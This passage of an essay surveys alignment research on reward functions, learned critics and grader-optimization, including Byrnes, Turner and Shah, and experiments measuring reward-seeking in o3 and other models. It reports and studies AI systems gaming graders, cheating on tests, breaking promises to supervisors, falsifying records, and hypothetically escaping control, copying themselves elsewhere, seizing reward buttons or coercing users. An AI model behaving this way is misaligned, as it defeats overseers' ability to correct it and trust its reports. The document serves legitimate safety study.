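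$$E(a) = \|\hat z(a) - z_{\text{goal}}\|_1$$

where $\hat z(a)$ is the model's predicted representation of the scene after those actions and $z_{\text{goal}}$ is its representation of the picture. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.

V-JEPA 2-AC picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, in laboratories that were not in its training data. It needed images of the intermediate steps as well as the goal, and took about 16 seconds to plan each action. This is good evidence that a planner can use a learned world model for short tasks. But the evaluator is only a hand-specified distance formula applied to learned representations, with no drives and no critic. A goal image of a cup on a shelf also doesn't specify that the arm should avoid hitting people while it moves the cup.

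### A reward that adapts to its user

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want the reward itself to be more flexible. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that future agents will learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. The rewards would come from things the agent can measure in the world, such as profits, exam results, energy use or a person's heart rate.

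No single measurement would let users direct such an agent toward whatever they want. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements to fit the user's request. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be the score on a Spanish exam. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network to improve that feedback. The agent itself optimizes the measurements, so a small amount of human data could guide a lot of learning.

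With invented numbers, suppose the network starts by giving 1 point per 1,000 steps and 2 points per hour of sleep.

| Day | First reward | After the user complains of exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps, 8 hours of sleep | 26 | 21 |
| 20,000 steps, 4 hours of sleep | 28 | 18 |

At first the agent scores highest by sending the user out for walks at night. Once the complaint halves the points for steps, the agent prefers the day with more sleep.

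In a podcast interview, Silver applied the idea to the paperclip maximizer. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would detect that too many paperclips were distressing people and change what it optimizes. He added that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

Unlike LeCun's intrinsic cost, this reward is continually learned from feedback, so it avoids the closure that Spizzirri warned about. But the agent can influence that feedback, which makes the learning process riggable in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues.

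### Byrnes on rewards that miss their target

Steven Byrnes works full-time on the alignment of agents with learned critics and world models. He agrees with LeCun, Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably take this form, but disputes that anyone knows what reward to give it.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) first criticizes the intrinsic cost, arguing that its drives of hunger, pain and curiosity would each give a capable agent a reason to escape human control. For example, a robot that dislikes a low battery and suspects that people may not recharge it would want to reach the charger without asking anyone. Designers could leave out these drives, but Byrnes thinks that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that most useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an agent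 reasons to seek power.

The social drives are supposed to counteract this. LeCun describes them only briefly, so Byrnes guesses how a developer might build them. In his version, people rate frames of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether the humans nearby are joyful or in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the developer freezes the network inside the intrinsic cost. An agent with this intrinsic cost could score very well by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it.

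If Byrnes's guess is right, the hard-wired part of the design contains a frozen learned evaluator. This network must generalize from the rated frames to anything the agent might bring about, and the critic must generalize from past costs to future ones. The planner can exploit errors in both. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent that likes watching happy people starts editing its own films and finds that certain textures produce an abnormally good score.

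Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, treats the adaptive reward the same way. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could force the user to exercise, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could use threats to get good feedback. Byrnes calls this space of rewards a "snake pit" and argues that even a clever outer process for choosing among the countless ways to combine a hundred measurements wouldn't help if every combination is dangerous.

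The argument depends on every combination being dangerous, which Byrnes supports with examples, not a proof. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues support a similar conclusion, but only for objectives that stay fixed, whereas Silver and Sutton rely on continual updating. That updating would work only if the feedback arrived while people could still change the agent, and if the agent were unable or unwilling to control the feedback.

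### When the critic judges a plan before the reward does

Even a correct reward may not determine what the agent does, because the agent chooses a plan by consulting its critic and receives the reward only after acting. Training moves the critic toward the reward, but the two can still differ in new situations. A capable agent that invents new plans will often encounter such situations.

Byrnes illustrates this with people, whose brains he regards as running a form of reinforcement learning. A highly addictive drug would produce a large reward, but many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. In his terms, the value function determines the choice, and it rates the drug as bad even though the reward function rates it as good. Some people even change their own reward to match the value function, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram to make drinking unpleasant.

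Refusing the drug is wise from the person's point of view. But the example is worrying for someone designing the reward, because the agent avoids what the reward favors and alters the reward so that it will keep avoiding it.

When a commenter asked about behavior outside the training data, Byrnes answered that an agent that never stops learning rarely stays outside it for long, because anything it tries becomes part of its experience. He allows exceptions for plans that can't be undone and situations the agent deliberately avoids. The table uses invented numbers and the temporal-difference rule from the chess section, with a step size of 0.5.

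| Plan | Critic's estimate before | Reward if tried | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a new tool that turns out to be bad | +5 | −10 | The agent tries it once, the estimate falls to −2.5, and it stops |
| Take an addictive drug | −5 | +10 | The agent never tries it, so the estimate stays at −5 |
| Copy itself to an outside server | +5 | −10 | The estimate falls to −2.5, but the copy already exists |

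Ordinary training handles the first case well, which is one reason developers often see it succeed. LeCun's rule that the intrinsic cost must never change doesn't help with the other two, because in both the error is in the critic.

A critic that differs from the reward can also prevent some kinds of reward hacking. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button. Byrnes expects it to want the button pressed, and to seize the button if it can. But it may not want to break open the wall and connect the wires behind the button, because its critic has learned to value the button and connecting the wires has never produced a reward. The commenter thought this was too delicate to rely on, since a slightly smarter agent would trace the reward back to the wires. Byrnes replied that understanding how a drug works doesn't make anyone addicted to it. His reply seems right for an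 agent that hasn't yet tried the wires, but if it ever connects them by accident, the critic will learn to value them too.

### Fitting desires too closely or too loosely

Training can bring the critic closer to the reward, but that may make matters worse if the reward is flawed. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay that Byrnes excerpts in *Reward Function Design* (2025), describes how too much training fits the agent's desires to the reward so closely that they include the reward's errors. For instance, if human approval counts as reward, the agent learns to want approval by any means, including kidnapping the families of the people who give it.

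Developers could stop updating the critic before it gets that far. The agent would then keep whatever desires it had, which depend on the order in which it happened to learn things. It would also have to extend those desires to situations that its training never covered. Byrnes thinks that switching off this learning after a set time is too crude. Blocking only certain updates might help, but he offers no general solution.

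Lying shows why it is difficult to decide when to freeze the critic. A reward based on visible behavior can punish only detected lies, so an undetected lie that gets results earns a reward. An agent's critic may at first rate all lying as bad. With more training, it learns to rate only detected lies as bad. If developers freeze the critic before then, they keep the broader aversion to lying, but they can't be sure that it covers misleading silences or half-truths.

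People face a similar temptation but don't give in completely. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being who offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out. He argues that pressing the button would still have consequences for him, because human brains can produce rewards from thoughts alone. People feel good or bad when they merely imagine how a friend would see them. Byrnes calls a reward that depends only on visible behavior and the state of the world "behaviorist", and thinks researchers should look for rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. He has only partial hypotheses about how the brain does this. A designer would need a way to read the agent's thoughts, and a network trained to do so could make its own mistakes.

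Another idea in the same collection is to score plans as well as their results. A paperclip maximizer could rate each plan on how many paperclips there will eventually be and on whether humans remain in control throughout, then average the two ratings. It would prefer a plan rated 6 for paperclips and 8 for control to one rated 10 and 1. A score based only on the final state couldn't penalize a plan for taking control away from people and handing it back later. Byrnes only outlines the proposal, and both ratings would rely on concepts the agent has learned.

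### Replies to the analysis

LeCun generally argues that better engineering can prevent dangerous agents from causing harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun blamed bad system design and poor oversight, saying the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly built enclosures. This fits part of Byrnes's argument, since Byrnes fears agents that do exactly what their objectives ask. They differ on whether developers can keep containing such agents as they become more capable.

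Byrnes accepts that developers can currently fix bad behavior by training an agent, watching what it does, switching it off if they don't like the result, and changing the reward. They could correct the CoastRunners boat this way. He expects the method to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by behaving well until it has copied itself elsewhere. Until then, products would keep improving whether or not anyone had solved the problem, so he sees commercial success as little evidence of safety. This also makes his prediction hard to test in advance. He thinks there might be warning signs, but that developers would train them away and count that as success.

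One commenter was more hopeful, because reward hacking also makes capable agents harder to build. An AI rewarded for research papers that look good will write convincing papers with wrong results, so companies would have to solve much of the problem before they could automate research. AlphaZero could become so strong through reinforcement learning alone because nobody can cheat at Go. Byrnes replied with the example of a reward button that the owner presses only after checking the outcome. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, the owner can wait until the money is in the bank. The agent would learn to produce real results but would still have a reason to seize the button once it could.

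Byrnes doesn't think the button would work for alignment research, because wrong arguments have persuaded experts in that field before. The commenter thinks that in many fields, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The grading experiments described earlier suggest this depends on the field, since learned graders worked well for competition proofs but not for medical answers.

A more modest remedy is to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. An agent with that goal has little reason to plan a takeover. Byrnes agrees that this might reduce the danger, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

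Byrnes limits his argument to agents that learn nearly all their behavior through reinforcement learning. Language models first learn to imitate human text, and he thinks they pick up much of their decent behavior that way. Writing in April 2025, he added that bad behavior of the kind he fears was already becoming more common as language models were trained with more reinforcement learning.

### Agents that plan or train in imagined futures

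Nobody has built the agents that this debate is about, but smaller systems already combine a reward, a critic and a learned world model. In some of them, the reward is easy to get right. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (Strang, Alès and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained on optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The standard method, branch-and-bound, splits a problem into subproblems until it has proved which solution is best. The agent chooses how to split and receives a fixed reward of −1 each time, while its critic estimates how many splits remain. If the agent has made 3 splits since a given point and the critic estimates that 20 remain, the critic's training target for that point is −23.

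The agent plans the way MuZero does, and it beat earlier reinforcement learning methods on four standard sets of problems. A bad estimate from its critic makes the search longer but can't make the answer wrong, because the method doesn't stop until it has a proof. A household robot or a fitness coach has no such proof available.

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in 2025, learns almost everything, including how to predict rewards. Its world model learns from recordings of people playing Minecraft. Added outputs of the network predict reward and value, and the agent then practices entirely in games that the model simulates. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. Obtaining a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent succeeded in 0.7% of games. It made an iron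 pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. Because the agent practices only in simulated games, no real result can correct reward or value predictions that are too high during practice. The developers reduced this risk by penalizing the agent for moving too far from the way people played.

Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with World Models*, kept imagination out of the critic's training. Their method, QWM, controls a simulated robot arm. Its critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and learns only from what happened when the arm moved. The world model helps only with choosing actions. The policy suggests several, the model predicts where each would lead, and the process repeats from the predicted states. With no reward until the task is complete, the score of an action is

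$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[Q(s_0, a) + \lambda V(s_1)\bigr]$$

where $V(s_1)$ is the value of the predicted next state. The program computes it in the same way from the critic's estimates there and the states beyond, and at the last step it uses the critic alone. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the imagined future counts. For a search two steps deep, the formula gives these weights:

| $\lambda$ | Critic's estimate now | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
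|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the critic overrates a state two steps ahead by 10 points, the action's score rises by 0.1 in the first case and by 2.5 in the second.

Dong and colleagues got the best results with $\lambda$ at about 0.2, and results were worse at much higher or lower settings. They attribute the drop at high settings to errors in the world model and the critic that accumulate with depth, although they didn't measure those errors separately. Searching two steps ahead generally worked better than searching one. Considering more actions helped at first, but considering too many could make the arm perform worse, as one would expect from the optimizer's curse.

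QWM learned faster than the same algorithms without search on tasks such as placing a can, fitting a nut over a peg and hanging up a tool. In the same number of steps, two leading methods that also use model predictions in training succeeded only at the easiest task, lifting an object. The comparison supports training the critic on real outcomes, though the methods differ in other ways. The arm did best when it searched both while gathering experience and during tests. One likely reason is that searching during training leads the arm to try the actions its critic rates most highly, so real results can correct the critic where it is too optimistic. In a simulator, a failed attempt does no damage and the arm can start again.

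## The dispute over agents that maximize a grader's score

Byrnes fears that a capable agent will exploit errors in its reward. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a common kind of design worsens this problem by giving the agent a reason to look for such errors. Rohin Shah, Byrnes and others replied at length, and experiments since 2025 have begun to test whether trained models seek high grades.

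### Diamonds and ratings

Turner gives the example of an AI meant to produce diamonds. An actor proposes plans, and a grader rates each one by its predicted number of diamonds. Suppose training works perfectly and the actor's only goal is a high rating. A plan that makes a million diamonds would rate well, but so would a plan containing a message that causes the grader to return an enormous number by mistake. The actor has no reason to prefer the plan that makes diamonds. Turner concludes that the designers have aligned the actor to the grader's ratings instead of to producing diamonds.

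The problem remains even if the grader is a purely mathematical rule, with no physical device to tamper with. One such rule is the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. Turner also imagines a panel of enhanced humans who deliberate for 5,000 years. Some possible plans would contain a sequence of commands that impairs the panel's thinking, making it stop early and return a huge number. This is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, since the actor deliberately searches for overrated plans.

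Turner expects the same trouble with graders for simpler goals, such as petting dogs or planting flowers, so he blames the design rather than the difficulty of the goal. He accepts one exception, a grader that gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to everything else. Such a grader can't be fooled, but it is useful only if people already know the plan they want.

### The two children

Turner compares two motives that a mother might give her son. "Evaluation-child" wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, while "value-child" wants to work hard and behave well.

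At first the two children act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so evaluation-child's model of her slightly overrates plans that involve spending time near him. Evaluation-child starts to work a little less and hang around the gym a little more. As he gets smarter, he finds bigger errors in the model. Eventually he discovers that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child could be just as clever, but that plan doesn't appeal to him because it involves no hard work.

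Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. One commenter imagined him reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain so that he would be less distracted in class. Turner agreed that this could happen, but thought that value-child wants to avoid such errors, while evaluation-child is trying to find them.

### Three uses of a grade

Turner's objection is easy to mistake for an objection to grading in general. He keeps three things apart:

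- Grading during training: people give an agent +1 whenever it touches a diamond, and training changes the agent so that it does so more often. The agent may come to want diamonds, or something else, without ever wanting the +1.
- Using a grader while planning: a man thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds like the most fun. He compares ratings, but he is after a fun day.
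- Wanting the grade: the man's only goal is to find the plan that he would rate as the most fun. A plan that tricked his sense of fun would suit him perfectly.

Turner calls an agent a grader-optimizer only if the grader's output is the main or only thing it optimizes. He makes a related criticism of agents that score every possible plan with a fixed utility function, as the wrapper mind that Millidge criticized would in the ideal case. Such an agent's search includes plans that fool the function, and it picks the plan with the highest score, so it can choose one of these plans even if it doesn't want a high score. Turner thinks a sensible agent would leave large parts of the space of plans unexplored.

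### Shah's reply about instilled values

Shah agrees that an agent searching widely for highly rated plans will exploit errors in the ratings. But he doesn't think designers should therefore aim for value-child, because they would still have to instill the values in him. They might instead produce a boy who values challenging work, so he enrolls in increasingly hard courses and his grades fall. Similarly, trainers who want an agent to make diamonds might reward a plan that makes pretty, transparent rocks that happen to be diamonds. The agent could learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and later fill the universe with quartz.

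The table uses invented numbers to compare the two failures.

| Plan | Real diamonds | Grader's rating | Count by an agent that values clear rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make diamonds | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Confuse the grader | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Make clear quartz | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Neither the agent that tries to maximize the grader's score nor the agent with instilled values produces any diamonds. The first confuses the grader, and the second makes quartz without interfering with the grader.

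Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. He thinks of them as influences on decisions that become active in particular situations, so one bad influence need not spoil the rest. His example is a man who is kind except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this about himself, he can stay away from the house. Turner argues that flaws in a grader matter more, because a single badly overrated plan can ruin the outcome if the agent searches widely enough to find it.

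Shah replied that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't find its errors. The grader could read all the reasoning behind a plan and reject any plan that would make the agent much smarter without improving the grader to match. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. The Go experiments give his view some support. KataGo was a far better player than the programs trained to attack it, but they kept finding positions that it misjudged, even after nine rounds of defense.

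Shah has the better argument about how the two designs compare. Values come from training, training usually relies on some kind of grader, and that grader's mistakes can become the agent's values. One advantage of Turner's position is that a grader used only in training has to judge only the behavior that occurs there, whereas an agent that wants the grade keeps testing its grader for as long as it runs. Shah thinks this advantage is smaller than it looks, because an agent with instilled values must also keep them intact as it becomes smarter. He suspects that several people would destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains.

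Turner later described the disagreement as one of degree. He thought it would be extremely hard to get good results from an agent that wants a high grade, and hard to get them from an agent with instilled values. He guessed that Shah would call the first very hard and the second hard.

### Byrnes on better graders and hidden conflict

Byrnes thought that Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change, judge plans only by their results and have an enormous range of plans to grade. A better grader could learn from new cases and mark a plan down for seeming sketchy. It could also tolerate some errors. For example, a grader that rated plans by comparing them with a billion known patterns would probably work about as well with a few missing.

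He also disputed the claim that instilling values removes the conflict between the actor and the grader. A programmer who tries to make an AI want diamonds has one concept of a diamond, and the AI may end up with another. If the AI then makes a vast quantity of something that only it would call diamonds, the programmer will say that it exploited a loophole, even though by the AI's standard it has found a brilliant way to make diamonds. No part of the AI is working against any other part, but the design seems free of conflict only because the description leaves out the programmer.

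After a conversation with Byrnes, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing and added the definition of grader optimization given above. The definition clears up the misunderstanding about graders in general. A grader that updates would leave fewer errors for the actor to find, but it wouldn't change the actor's goal, so Turner's concern still applies if the actor learns faster than the grader. However, the definition doesn't address Byrnes's point about the programmer, which seems correct and is another form of Shah's objection.

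### The search for a definition

Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent proposes a change to its current plan, predicts the consequences, counts the diamonds in the predicted future, and keeps the change if the count goes up. Shah said this looked like a standard planner optimizing the output of a grader, and asked what made it different.

Turner answered in part that his diamond agent judges a plan by how many diamonds it would produce, while a grader-optimizer judges it by the number its diamond counter would report, so only the grader-optimizer gains by corrupting the counter. He also argued that training shapes which plans an agent proposes. An agent rewarded for high readings on the counter would have learned to propose plans such as studying the counter's code, but an agent trained on diamonds would have had no reason to develop that habit.

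Shah replied that a good enough counter would give low readings to plans for corrupting it, so the counter's quality is decisive. If the difference between the designs is what training rewarded, arguing for one of them requires comparing training histories, which Turner's essays mostly leave out. Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line.

A later commenter made the argument more clearly. Saying that people do what they feel motivated to do is almost a tautology, and so is saying that an agent follows its evaluator. A hedonist, more specifically, thinks about how to feel good and does whatever leads to that. It therefore matters whether the agent's goal refers to the part of its world model that represents the diamonds or the part that represents its own evaluator returning a high number. Turner found nothing to disagree with.

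A remark of Turner's suggests a way to tell an ordinary planner from a grader-optimizer. Suppose someone offers an agent the possible plan that its evaluator would rate highest. A grader-optimizer would want to carry it out more than anything else, while an ordinary planner might be curious about it but would have no strong wish to carry it out, since the rating could be a mistake. So the distinction is real in clear cases. But it doesn't show which kind of agent a given training method will produce, which is why it gives Shah little reason to stop using human approval in training.

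### Searching less and staying close to familiar behavior

The optimizer's curse gets worse as an agent compares more plans, so one remedy is to compare fewer. Turner describes choosing among three research projects while in a bad mood. The mood might lead him to choose the wrong project, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal. Shah points out that the safety of a list of three plans depends on the process that wrote it, and training may have shaped that process to suggest plans that fool the grader. A short list is safer when people set the options themselves. Turner thinks an agent has much less opportunity to fool anyone when it chooses among a few fixed actions than when it can write three paragraphs of English.

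Accepting the first plan rated above a threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because plans that fool the grader can also be rated that highly. The KL penalty used with language models keeps an agent close to familiar behavior, but a high enough score can always outweigh it.

Quantilization sets a firm limit instead. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Turner, includes a formal definition. The agent starts from a base distribution $P$, which might be the plans a person would be likely to choose. It ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of $q$. Then it draws one of these at random:

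$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the top share } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If several plans tie at the cutoff, they share the remaining probability. No plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $P$, however highly the grader rates it. If a person would choose a disastrous plan one time in a million and $q$ is 1%, the agent chooses it at most one time in 10,000.

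In an example with invented numbers, there are 1,000 equally likely plans. Two fool the grader, so they get the highest ratings, but their true worth is −1,000 each. The grader rates the other 998 correctly, and their worth is spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Rule | Chance of picking a plan that fools the grader | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top plan | 100% | −1,000 |
| Draw from the top 1% | 20% | −120 |
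| Draw from the top 10% | 2% | 73 |
| Draw from all plans | 0.2% | 48 |

Drawing from the top 10% is the best of these rules, but the agent can't tell that without knowing how many plans fool the grader and how much harm those plans do.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar result for an agent that sees inflated rewards in a few "corrupt" states. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward passes a threshold, and stays there. If $k$ of $n$ states are corrupt and rewards run from 0 to 1, the threshold is $1 - \sqrt{k/n}$. With one corrupt state in 10,000, that is 0.99. If at least 100 states pass, at most one of them is corrupt, so the agent's true reward averages at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The guarantee requires good states to far outnumber corrupt ones.

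Turner doubts that this condition holds when the plans are long and $P$ gives them all equal probability. Plans that make many diamonds may then be rarer than plans that only appear to, in which case no value of $q$ would help. Using human behavior as the base distribution is safer, but it confines the agent to actions people might plausibly take. The limit also weakens over a series of choices. If an agent draws from the top 10% at each of five steps, a harmful sequence can become up to 100,000 times as likely as under $P$.

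### Whether trained models seek their grade

Turner wrote in 2022 that he didn't expect training to produce grader-optimizers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tests a very simple case, in which a language model writes an answer, grades it from 0 to 1, and receives that grade as its reward. If the answers deserve 0.6 on average, honest grading yields an average reward of 0.6, while always giving full marks yields 1. The models inflated their grades. But reinforcement would teach that habit whether or not a model wanted a high grade, so the result is weak evidence about the models' motives.

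A more informative experiment changes what a model believes about its grader and then checks whether its behavior changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain feature $f$, such as a particular style of Python code, while users or the developer prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

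$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where $R$ is the share of answers that show the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with its grader. The documents have to set the two parties against each other, because models that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

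They then tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at four points in its capabilities training, before any safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader over other parties grew during training, while its behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

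| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The pattern was similar in a test that tempted the model to falsify records. Training a model to cheat on its tests also increased the tendency. The average gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

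This is strong evidence against the view that reinforcement learning never makes models aim to satisfy a grader. The late version of o3 behaved much like evaluation-child. But the measure can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. The increase during training was also weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks.

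Researchers at OpenAI found that, during the same training, o3's reasoning contained more and more speculation about how someone might reward, grade or monitor its answers, even in tests where the reasoning did not get longer. Later training had mixed effects. In the test about falsifying records, such speculation fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and bad behavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where the model read that a high score would block its deployment, speculation rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and bad behavior from 1.7% to 10.8%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the improvement on the first test came from better motives or whether the model had stopped writing the speculation down.

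In everyday use, the same researchers confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.01% of a sample of coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. One skeptic reports from experience that models that cheat heavily on benchmarks can be honest and useful when discussing software design, which has no answer key. Some cheating may also be habit, such as always skipping the difficult tests, rather than a flexible pursuit of the grade. So a model may seek its grade in situations that resemble its training and behave differently elsewhere. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to break the rules mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

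In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) also ran a small test of Shah's question about how to instill values. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. It learned to cheat anyway, and continuing to reward it for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. When the original model was trained on the same tasks, its cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

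In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Halfway through training, models trained on a constitution answered 60% of new requests of this kind, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end the gap had nearly closed. In 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% of the original model's, they first argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about as long as the others, so the delay probably didn't come from that rule. Giving reasons for the rules also made little difference.

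These results support Shah's worry, since training with a later grader overrode much of what the models had learned from an earlier one. Some of the earlier training did last, as the models trained on a constitution still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike the programming ones. Turner's argument also relies on value-child noticing when a situation is likely to change his values and trying to avoid it. The experiment didn't test this, because the models had no choice about their training.
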